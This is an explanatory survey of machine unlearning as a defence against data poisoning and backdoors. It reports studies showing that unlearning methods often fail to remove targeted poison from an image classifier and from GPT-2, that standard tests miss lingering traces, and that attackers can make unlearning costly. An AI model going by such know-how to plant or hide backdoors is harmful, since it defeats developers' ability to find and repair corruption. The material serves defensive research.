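Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model with much less computation than retraining. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for a strict definition, under which the resulting model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Neither teaching a model to refuse certain questions nor filtering its outputs meets this standard.

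*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular data and "unlearning" for removing a behaviour, including one caused by poisoned data that developers have only partly identified. After an attack, the developer mainly cares about removing the behaviour. Retraining the model without the identified examples would achieve untraining, but the undetected ones could plant the same backdoor again.

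Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an easier task than a real developer would face. They supplied each method with the exact set of poisoned examples and allowed it up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. One model was an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The other was GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, which they trained to judge film reviews. Poisoned examples made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the data.

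No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining. The simplest method, which continues training on the clean data, worked fairly well against poison that made the image classifier worse overall. In the most heavily poisoned case, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%. But it usually failed against attacks that changed the answer only for chosen inputs. General accuracy stayed high under those attacks, so a developer who checked nothing else could mistake a model that was still poisoned for a repaired one. Another method, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, reduced the image classifier to guessing in the tests with poison that lowered overall accuracy.

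Standard tests of unlearning can mislead. They typically check whether the model still treats the deleted examples as familiar. Researchers developed a stricter test in which they added faint random noise to some training examples, recorded the noise, and later measured whether the model still responded to it. Most methods did well on the standard test, but the noise test found traces of the deleted data after every method tested. A developer could rehearse removal by adding such noise to some harmless examples in advance, then checking whether the model still responds to it after they are deleted.

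Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples seem to move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more computation than the methods allow. They also seem to move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so more clean training doesn't move them back. Experiments with simpler models supported both explanations. The second would help explain why clean data did so little to dilute the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

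Results are mixed when developers have found only some of the poisoned data. Goel and colleagues found that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most important to the bad examples, removed a simple backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. It also noticeably reduced general accuracy, and it failed completely when the attack had swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

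Later work has not overturned the 2024 finding. *MUBox* (2025) reports that success at removal varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the developer has identified the poisoned data. One method maintained accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods for removing corruption get rapidly worse when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad data.

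Some developers will no longer have the original data, for example because they deleted users' conversations for privacy. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a method for this situation. The developer collects a small set of similar bad examples and briefly trains the faulty model on them, which makes the fault worse. The resulting change in the weights indicates the direction of the fault, and the developer moves the original weights the opposite way:

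repaired weights = faulty weights − *k* × (worsened weights − faulty weights)

The number *k* controls the size of the correction. The developer has to know what kind of corruption to imitate, which is plausible for open abuse but much harder for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

Attackers may also target the removal process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to make unlearning slow and computationally demanding, then ask the company to delete that data. The attack works against methods whose running time depends on the data, and has much the same effect as flooding a website with requests. Returning to a saved checkpoint takes the same time whatever users have submitted.

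A repair that appears to work may not last. Yoon, Jun and No cite experiments in which a small amount of further training brought back material that a model seemed to have forgotten. A system that learns from its users gets further training with every update, so staff need to keep testing for the old fault long after the repair.
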